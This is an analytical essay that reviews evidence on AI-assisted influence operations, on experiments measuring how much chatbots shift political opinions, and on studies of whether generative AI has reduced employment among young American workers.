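A developer can observe some deliberate disinformation directly, because the operators have accounts on its service. OpenAI has published cases since 2024 and rates many of them on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure from the Brookings Institution. Category One is activity on a single platform with no sign of spread beyond the operation's own accounts. In Category Three, an operation uses several platforms and some real users have started to pick up its material. In higher categories, it reaches the mainstream media or wins over prominent people.

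The first scores were low. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the five operations OpenAI described in May 2024 scored above 2. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, getting the material to people in a way that seemed credible.

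Several later cases fit that explanation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT for covert posts about American AI. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI put the activity against data centres in Category One. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operation used ChatGPT to write social media posts pointing readers to the site, but these typically got few views. Its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

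The operations that scored higher used audiences that others had already built. In 2025 OpenAI gave a Category 4 rating to a Chinese operation that had placed long anti-American articles in Latin American media, possibly by paying for them. OpenAI could not find out how many people had read them. In October 2026 OpenAI reported an Iranian operation, also rated Category 4, and a Russian one rated Category 5 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

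*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles on the US-Iran conflict to small and midsize publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles across roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. By contrast, the operators' mass-produced social media comments attracted few likes or replies. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to help forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

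The ratings have clearly gone up, but they don't show that AI caused the increase. In the Russian case, the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI usually did not see them using it for campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Human employees did much of the centre's research. The operation might have spread nearly as far without a chatbot. ChatGPT probably contributed more to the Iranian operation, since it improved the articles that editors then accepted, although the operators could have hired a good translator instead.

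A Breakout rating also measures how far content spread, not whether it changed what people believed. An outlet with 2 million followers may have shown a planted article to only a few thousand of them, and some of those readers may have disbelieved it or already agreed with it. Digital Watch, summarising OpenAI's February 2026 report in *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, noted that the impact of one Russian network's posts depended more on the reach and coordination of its accounts than on its use of AI.

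OpenAI's reports are also a poor guide to the total number of operations, because they cover only the operators OpenAI caught using its own service. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use several models at different stages of their work, and someone running an open-weight model on a private machine has no account for OpenAI to ban. Bans don't always stop operators either. *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian group, first reported by OpenAI a year earlier, that had returned to ChatGPT and was making its videos with other companies' tools.

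### Experiments on changing people's minds

Researchers can use randomised experiments to test whether a model can change someone's beliefs once it has their attention. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest such experiment. Across three studies, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues.

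Participants first rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. In the treatment group, the model then tried to persuade them to adopt a particular position over two to ten turns of conversation, after which they rated the statement again. The effect is the difference in final ratings between this group and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. It averaged 9.4 points, and was 11.8 for a version of GPT-4o from March 2025. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it talked with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written.

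One month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. The effect was surprisingly durable for a chat that lasted about nine minutes, although most of the change had gone.

In the experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant increased the persuasive effect by only 0.4 points on average. Telling the model simply to be persuasive produced an effect of 8.3 points, while telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6. The focus on facts and evidence also worked better than storytelling or moral appeals. Conditions that produced more checkable claims per conversation generally persuaded more people.

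Those claims were often less accurate. Overall, automated checks, validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims as accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 62% when told to use information and 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods may be a by-product of producing so many claims. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. A campaign could therefore spread false claims just by asking a chatbot to argue as well as it can, which is a good reason not to treat lawful persuasion and misinformation as separate problems.

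*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes experiments run around the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Participants had three to five rounds of conversation with a model that argued for one side. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that more than 2,000 people took part in the US presidential experiment, and that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale.

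That is smaller than the typical effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, probably because people hold firmer views on a presidential candidate than on, say, a detail of transport policy. It is still larger than the effect researchers usually find for video advertisements, according to Lin and colleagues. Roughly a third of the effect lasted for more than a month. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), pointed out that the models spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when explicitly told to remain truthful.

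Neither study showed whether a chatbot was better than a skilled human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included crowd workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

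Speed and length explain a good deal of the gap. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced nearly 300 words almost at once. In a second study, 43 debaters returned for coaching against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. The AI's advantage may therefore be much smaller in door-to-door canvassing or in a medium where people don't read 300-word replies.

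### Why the effect may shrink in a campaign

Participants in experiments are paid for their attention, while a campaign has to compete for it with whatever else voters could be doing. Hackenburg and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, call this perhaps the most important limit on their results, because people may be least willing to have the long, fact-heavy conversations that persuade best. However, participants continued for seven turns on average, even though they could have stopped after two and still been paid. Some people evidently find arguing with a chatbot interesting, although those who sign up for online surveys may be more willing to do it than most.

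The participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which could bias the result in either direction. The warning could have put them on their guard, in which case a covert chatbot would be more persuasive outside the laboratory. Or they might have been unusually cooperative because they knew they were in a study.

The experiments usually compare a persuasive conversation with no persuasive conversation. In a campaign, someone who doesn't talk to a chatbot may hear from a canvasser or read a newspaper, so the chatbot's added effect is smaller than the experimental one. Opponents also respond, and if both parties use equally persuasive chatbots and reach similar voters, the effects could largely cancel out, even though each chatbot persuades people when tested separately.

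Most people don't ask chatbots to argue with them. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5% and 18% of queries in conversations with Grok and ChatGPT (the latter from WildChat's donated collection) were political, according to Bode and Groome. Users asked for facts much more often than for judgments such as whom to vote for. Still, before the British local elections of May 2026, nearly 5% of voters said they had used a chatbot to decide how to vote, according to Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*. A chatbot that answers such a request without being told to favour a side may have a much smaller effect than the models in the experiments, or may move different users in different directions.

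### From opinions to votes

Changing someone's answer on a 100-point survey scale does not necessarily change how they vote. The best evidence that AI persuasion changes behaviour comes from the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children. This shows that the effects aren't confined to survey answers. However, giving a little money straight after a conversation is easier than abandoning a party weeks later, so the result doesn't transfer directly to elections.

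A large effect in an experiment can become a small one across an electorate. Suppose a chatbot shifts the people exposed to it by 3 points towards one candidate, 5% of voters are exposed, and a third of the shift lasts until polling day. The average shift across the electorate is then 3 × 0.05 × 1/3, or 0.05 points. Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption changed | Average shift across the electorate |
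|---|---|
| None | 0.05 points |
| Immediate shift of 10 points instead of 3 | 0.17 points |
| All of the shift lasts, as it might on the eve of the vote | 0.15 points |
| 40% of voters exposed instead of 5% | 0.40 points |
| 0.1% of voters exposed instead of 5% | 0.001 points |

The calculation multiplies its inputs, so exposure, the least certain of them, matters most. Experiments put the immediate shift and the share that lasts within a factor of about three, whereas plausible figures for exposure differ by a factor of several hundred. A planted article might reach one voter in a thousand. Two in five Americans may have looked up election information with AI, but most presumably did not encounter a model arguing for a candidate, so 40% is far too high for the kind of persuasion tested in the experiments.

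The calculation also assumes that everyone exposed is pushed the same way. If 60% of them used a chatbot that favoured one candidate and 40% used an equally persuasive one that favoured the opponent, the net shift would fall to 0.01 points. A developer's bias could therefore matter more than a campaign's chatbot, because a popular model that leaned slightly towards one party would push all its users in the same direction, and there might be no rival model to offset the effect.

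Even 0.05 points could decide a very close race. If each point meant that one voter in a hundred changed sides, 500 people in an electorate of a million would switch, and the margin would move by 1,000 votes. Nobody could detect this shift from the election result or from a typical poll of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of about 3 points, sixty times the size of the effect. To measure it, researchers would need to know who used which chatbot, and ideally to have assigned the chatbots at random.

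Studies of the 2026 midterms published by late November describe what chatbots answered and how many people used them, but they don't estimate how many votes changed. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a team including Adam Berinsky of MIT is studying how chatbots answered different voters, but that the researchers considered it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

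### Are the fears overblown?

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that fears of generative AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation are overblown. More false stories need not mean more believers, because readers already had more than they wanted and only a small minority seek them out. Better quality may not help much either, and can conflict with a propagandist's wish to seem authentic. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper, personalisation may also have little effect because most recipients pay no attention to political messages.

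Two of these authors, Simon and Altay, returned to the subject after the 2024 elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they concluded that the predicted large effects had not happened and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI.

Parts of the argument have held up well. Personalisation added less than half a point in the experiments of 2025, and mass-produced comments still attract little interest. Its weakest claim now is that AI had not been shown to make content more persuasive. That was true in 2023, but by 2026 AI had beaten champion debaters. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, Argyle takes the two large studies of 2025 as evidence of an extensive threat of misinformation. That seems too strong if it means a threat already realised. Both studies supplied the audience, so neither refutes Simon and his co-authors' point about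 attention.

The absence of a large effect in 2024, however, does not rule out a small one that nobody could measure, and both the models and the operations have changed since. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), which draws on an analysis from the legal website Just Security, warned before the midterms that the danger was growing. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who exposed the company's internal research, told Xinhua that operations of a quality impossible in 2016 had become extremely cheap, and that an operator can keep rewording a post until a version gets past moderators.

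Coordinated AI accounts could weaken the argument about attention too. Hackenburg and colleagues note that covert operations reportedly now use AI to hold two-way conversations with members of the public. An operator could run hundreds of accounts that reply to people in a forum they already read, agree with one another and make an unusual opinion seem common. The persuasion experiments don't test this, because each participant talked to a single partner. Few people engaged with the fake comments OpenAI reported finding, which is some reason to doubt that the tactic works, but investigators are least likely to notice the most convincing accounts.

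I think most sceptics would concede that a stronger reply starts with how people now find information. The obstacle Nimmo described in 2024 was distribution, but popular chatbots already reach voters, who come to them with questions. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them, according to Xinhua. Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots often gave wrong answers because they had cited inaccurate websites, some apparently written with AI. Someone who wants to deceive voters might therefore do better to publish web pages that chatbots will cite than to post comments that people ignore.

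A developer can also change its model's influence without meaning to. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, which were thought to be the same size but differed in their later training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The increase in persuasiveness was larger than the researchers predicted from training a model with a hundred times the computing power. People who want developers' safety frameworks to cover persuasion can point to this result, since it concerns an ordinary product update. Developers can also measure such changes before each release and correct them afterwards.

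## Measuring effects on jobs

Researchers can't assign chatbots at random to half of a country's employers, so most of the evidence on jobs comes from comparing occupations in which AI could do much of the work with those in which it could do little. To make this comparison, economists first have to score each occupation's exposure to AI.

### How economists score exposure

The scores start from O*NET, an American government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. In a widely used scheme that Eloundou and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024, GPT-4 rated whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task gets full weight if the model could do this alone, half weight if it would need additional software, and no weight otherwise.

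Anthropic's researchers built another measure from what people ask Claude to do. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the measure counts a task only if the first scheme rates it as feasible and people use Claude for it at work often enough. Tasks that people hand over completely to Claude get full weight, and tasks they work through with Claude get half.

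Suppose a copywriter has ten tasks that take equal time. A model could halve the time for four tasks by itself and for another four with extra software. Tasks that need extra software count half, so the occupation scores (4 + 0.5 × 4)/10, or 0.6. If people hand two of those eight tasks entirely to Claude and do another three with its help, the score for observed use is (2 + 0.5 × 3)/10, or 0.35. The second measure counts only tasks that the first also counts, so a result that holds under both has less independent support than it seems to.

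A score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of copywriters will lose their jobs. If copy takes half as long to write and becomes cheaper, clients may order more of it, and employment could rise or fall depending on how much more they order. A copywriter's employer also may not use AI at all. About 25% of American workplaces used it in late 2026, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg (2026) cites in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

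Employers can also change the tasks within a job. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to score the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 for exposure to AI. From the third quarter of 2023, shifts in which jobs employers advertised explained 52% of the decline in average exposure. Changes in the tasks within similar jobs explained another 39.5%, and the interaction between the two explained the rest. A fixed score for each job would miss these changes in tasks, and O*NET resurveys each occupation only about every five years. AI was probably not the only reason for the decline, because average exposure peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

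### Comparing exposed and less exposed workers

The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in employment in occupations exposed to AI with the change in less exposed ones. If employment went from 100 before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 97 afterwards in exposed occupations, and from 100 to 104 in less exposed ones, the difference is 7 points. Economists can attribute those 7 points to AI only if employment in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

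Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before 2022, but even if they did, they might not have continued to. Exposed occupations are disproportionately well-paid office jobs. A change in interest rates or a shift to working from home could affect these jobs differently from construction jobs, for example.

The method can also exaggerate job losses when workers change occupation. If 5 of 100 exposed workers move into a less exposed group of 100, the groups will have 95 and 105 workers. Exposed employment is then 9.5% below the other group's, although everyone still has a job. Conversely, the comparison would show no effect if AI reduced employment equally in both groups.

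### The gap among young American workers

The most discussed evidence of an effect comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025 and since revised, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure.

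The study found no sign of economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. There was no comparable gap for experienced workers.

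The 19% is a gap between two groups, so it is easy to misread as a fall of 19%. If the less exposed group grew from 100 to 110, a 19% gap puts the exposed group at 110 × 0.81, or 89.1, which is an absolute fall of 10.9%. The same gap could accompany very different changes in the number of jobs:

| Less exposed group, starting from 100 | Exposed group with a 19% gap | Absolute change in exposed group |
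|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81.0 | −19.0% |
| 110 (roughly what happened) | 89.1 | −10.9% |
| 125 | 101.3 | +1.3% |

A gap this large among young workers can barely affect the national total. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates these figures monthly, reports that workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample in November 2022. About 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups, so young exposed workers made up roughly 4% of everyone in the sample. An 11% fall in their employment is less than half a percent of all jobs in the sample. Within the age group, growth in less exposed work offset most of the loss, so the group's total employment fell by only 1.9%.

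The gap has widened from 15% in the data through July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute it to reduced hiring. Young workers left their jobs less often after 2022, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly diverged between exposed and less exposed occupations, but the records exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid exposed occupations.

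The most direct evidence for an effect of AI comes from how people use it. The economists used Anthropic's data on Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to the model (automated use) from those in which they mostly work alongside it (collaborative use). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automated use. This association weakened steadily with age and almost disappeared for workers over 50. Collaborative use was not associated with losses, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly higher employment.

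### Interest rates, overhiring and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher borrowing costs can make firms stop hiring. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added a measure of how strongly each occupation had responded to past changes in interest rates. The estimated decline in employment for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, went from 17.9% to 17.8%. The small change is reassuring, but the measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on consultancies and software firms. In a Census Bureau study, Tucker attributed up to a quarter of a similar decline to monetary policy.

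Another possibility is that firms hired too many office workers during the pandemic and later cut back. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed ones, did rise about 13 percentage points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, which leaves 17 that overhiring doesn't easily explain. Relative employment was also back to its 2018–2019 level by late 2022, but it kept falling for more than three years afterwards. Excluding technology firms, which were notorious for overhiring, made little difference.

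Differences in education are harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated decline fell from 18% to 9%. In a larger sample of firms, with data starting in 2021, the same adjustment reduced it from 19% to 6%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Whether researchers should adjust for education depends on why graduates are struggling. If the pandemic disrupted their schooling and left them less prepared for work, estimates that don't adjust for education attribute the pandemic's effects to AI. But universities teach a great deal of written, standardised knowledge, which language models are good at reproducing. If that is why employers want fewer graduates, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The estimates with and without the adjustment are best read as a range.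 Young workers exposed to AI also fell behind in occupations with few graduates, which favours AI as an explanation.

The timing of the decline makes it less likely that AI caused the whole gap. With the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says other causes probably explain the earlier part. This timing fits the slow spread of AI through workplaces, but it also means a chart starting in November 2022 makes AI's effect look larger than it is.

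ADP's customers aren't typical of American employers, and the sample includes few firms with fewer than ten employees. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it fell only 2.2 points. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration. The decline in white-collar industries therefore looks real, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% figure to all young Americans.

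### Hires, departures and earlier recessions

Meng and Chen looked for the same decline in public data. One of their sources, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, counts hires, departures and employment in each industry and state. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44, in both exposed and other industries. By late 2025, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to the level expected from the other three groups.

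After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, the same calculation gives relative declines of about 15% and 18% among young workers in exposed industries. Language models cannot have caused either, so such a decline is not by itself evidence of an effect from AI. But in the earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, while this time their employment seems to have held steady or grown slightly. The recent decline is also outside the usual range for periods without a downturn.

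Meng and Chen then shuffled the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector. About 12% of these random assignments produced a result at least as extreme as the one from the real scores. Much of the pattern may therefore reflect trends across whole sectors, such as finance or information, rather than which industries within them were most exposed to AI.

Their results from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the American unemployment rate, depend heavily on the method. National totals show a relative decline of about 12%. When each combination of occupation, state and month counts equally, the decline shrinks to about 2% and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

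Even the finding about reduced hiring depends partly on which jobs researchers count. Someone who starts a job in February and leaves in March counts as one hire and one departure, but isn't counted in employment at the end of the quarter. Including such short jobs raises both hires and departures without altering the net change in employment. Meng and Chen conclude that public totals can't show whether employers recruited fewer young people, left vacancies unfilled or ended jobs sooner.

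Layoffs may matter more for some groups than the ADP data suggest. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows unemployment insurance claims in California, which people make after losing a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees. But people who have never had a job usually can't file a claim, so the tracker will miss most of the effect if it comes from reduced hiring.

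### Studies that find little or no effect

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked Danish workers about their use of AI instead of inferring it from their occupations. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, in late 2023 and again in 2024, and linked the answers to administrative records. In the 2026 version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. In the 2025 version, they also found no effect for early-career jobs, intensive users or workplaces that had invested heavily in AI.

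AI had nevertheless changed the work people did. Workplaces added tasks such as checking AI's output, and some people who adopted chatbots moved into better-paid occupations, though too few to raise average earnings. According to Meng and Chen, young workers' employment in Denmark declined, but the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. A study that relied only on exposure scores might have attributed the decline to AI.

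The Danish result is strong evidence against large early effects on the people and workplaces that adopted chatbots. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because it covers only the first two years after ChatGPT's launch, to late 2024, and models now do much longer tasks. The comparison can also miss some effects on employers that don't use AI. If firms without chatbots stopped recruiting juniors because they expected to need fewer of them, or lost business to firms that had adopted AI, employment could fall in both groups.

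The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how quickly the mix of occupations in the United States is changing. Its October 2025 report found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the difference began before AI was widespread, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). A further analysis in October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes's *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). These findings are compatible with the payroll study, which also found no economy-wide displacement. A decline in a group that makes up about 4% of employment would barely change a measure covering all workers.

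Evidence on new graduates conflicts more directly. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but there was still no significant increase. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the new graduates most exposed to AI and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they went into lower-paying sectors.

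Differences in what the studies measured could explain some of this. An accounting graduate who takes a job in a café is employed, so the change doesn't affect the unemployment rate. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison also covers graduates of every subject, so a fall concentrated in the most exposed subjects would be smaller in the average.

Average pay can also mislead, because it rises when lower-paid workers leave and aren't replaced. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. AI may have made those workers more productive, or firms may have employed fewer junior staff. If a firm has five senior staff on $60,000 and five juniors on $30,000, and doesn't replace two juniors who leave, average pay rises from $45,000 to $48,750 without anyone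 getting a raise.

### How large an effect could a null result hide?

A study that finds no statistically significant effect has not necessarily shown that the effect is small. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, examined how large an effect several such studies could have missed. They based their benchmark for a large effect on surveys in which American workers reported spending 4.1 to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and saving 1.4 to 2.2% of their hours. In the benchmark case, employers convert all the saved time into lower employment.

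One of their tests compares employment growth in 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025. Employment grew about 0.7% less in occupations where observed AI use was one standard deviation higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2% less to 0.8% more. (If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.) Because the interval includes zero, the result isn't statistically significant. If employers had converted all the saved time into job cuts, growth would have been 1.2 to 1.4% lower, which is also inside the interval. The data are therefore compatible with no displacement and with as much displacement as the reported time savings could produce.

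Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a certain size if the effect exists. Economists often aim for 80%. Given the uncertainty in this test, it would detect a true effect of 1.2 to 1.4% only about 36 to 46% of the time. The study would therefore find no statistically significant effect more often than not, even if employers had cut employment in proportion to the hours saved.

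Meng and Chen also re-estimated the Yale Budget Lab's comparison using the Current Population Survey, measuring the fall in employment per unit of working time spent with AI. People report saving roughly 0.36 hours for each hour they use AI, so the fall would be 0.36 if these savings turned fully into job losses. The data put the upper limit at 0.39. In an occupation where people spend 10% of their time using AI, full conversion would therefore reduce employment by about 3.6%, while the data rule out only falls larger than about 3.9%. A similar re-estimate of a study by Chandar gave an upper limit of 0.45, compared with a full-conversion benchmark of 0.35.

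Since 0.39 is only slightly above 0.36, modest changes in the assumptions could reverse the first conclusion. The calculation assumes that time spent with AI is proportional to an occupation's exposure score and that every occupation responds in the same way. Meng and Chen also made several of their choices after seeing the results. Their argument is still a good reason for studies that find no effect to also report which effects they rule out. The Danish study does this with its 2% limit, which makes it more informative than a study that reports only a null result.

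More precise data would help the test of 686 occupations exclude full conversion, but its standard error, the measure of uncertainty used to calculate the interval, would have to fall by 51 to 64% if the estimate stayed the same. Uncertainty typically shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so this would take roughly four to eight times as much data.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

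Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it omits hiring freezes, vacancies that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. In June 2026, Goldman used a model to estimate that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by a net 11,000 or so jobs a month.

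If young workers are losing out mainly because firms hire fewer of them, even an accurate count of layoffs misses most of the effect. Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) suggests that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* describes a "low-hire, low-fire" job market.

The count can also be too high, because employers choose which reason to give. A firm with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising. The stated reasons are also unstable. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, employers cited AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace workers can't have fallen by 97% in five months, but a few large announcements or a change in the fashionable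 explanation could produce such a drop.

AI can also cause layoffs without doing the work of the people laid off. Andy Challenger, who works at the firm, said in April that money for jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the people who did them. A company might dismiss its event planners to pay for data centres even though no chatbot can plan its events. Those job losses would not be evidence that any model can do an event planner's work, and restricting a model's features might not prevent them.

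Lichtenberg compares the layoffs with Goldman's estimate that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend. Subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong, because the layoff figure counts announcements and the construction figure is an estimate relative to a trend. The construction work also ends when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off copywriter can't easily become an electrician.

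### Requiring employers to report

In November 2025 Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their jobs to the Department of Labor every quarter, and the department would have to publish the results (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). CIO Dive reported that a draft of the bill applied to public companies, covered layoffs "largely due to" AI, and required reports within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Three House members introduced a version in June 2026, according to *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (Office of Rep. Steven Horsford, 2026).

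The Senate proposal also covers hiring, retraining and positions that employers leave unfilled because of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. Data on unfilled positions would probably be the most useful, given the evidence on hiring, but they are also the hardest to report accurately. A manager who has always taken on five trainees and now wants four may have a tighter budget, a new AI assistant and weaker applicants, and may not know which of these caused the change.

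The word "largely" leaves room for judgment about layoffs too. If a company cut 300 jobs for three reasons, including AI, it could reasonably report that none of the cuts was largely due to AI. Companies that reported candidly would get worse headlines than those that wrote "restructuring". A legal duty to report would reveal some cuts that firms never announce, but their explanations would not be much more reliable than those in press releases.

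A better rule would require employers to report facts that they know and auditors can check. These include how many people they hired and lost in each occupation and age group, how many vacancies they advertised, and which AI tools they introduced in which teams and when. Researchers could then estimate the effect instead of relying on employers' opinions. Employers would find this more burdensome, and researchers would need to protect workers' privacy, but large companies already hold most of this information in their payroll and purchasing systems.

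### Data that could separate the explanations

The explanations for the decline among young workers predict different patterns in such records.

| Explanation | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| AI does junior work | Junior hiring falls after a team adopts AI, mainly for the tasks it takes over |
| Higher interest rates | Hiring falls most at firms that depend on borrowing, whether or not they use AI, and recovers as rates fall |
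| Pandemic overhiring | Firms that expanded most in 2020–2022 cut most, then stop near their earlier size |
| Disrupted education | Students whose schooling the pandemic interrupted do worse in many kinds of work, and later graduates recover |
| Remote work | Junior hiring falls most in teams that seldom meet in person |
| AI spending squeezes payrolls | Heavy spenders cut many kinds of jobs, including ones AI can't do |

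No existing American source has the data needed to check all of these. ADP's records are timely and detailed, but the firms are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't tell which had adopted AI. As a rough substitute, they compared states. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states slowest to adopt it. This pattern would be expected if AI were responsible, but states with heavy AI use also differ in their industries.

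In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its survey question on businesses' use of AI to cover any business function, so economists can't directly compare earlier answers with later ones. Meng and Chen, in their paper on null results, recommend that employment trackers also report the hours people spend using AI in each occupation, so that researchers don't have to guess how exposure scores relate to actual use.

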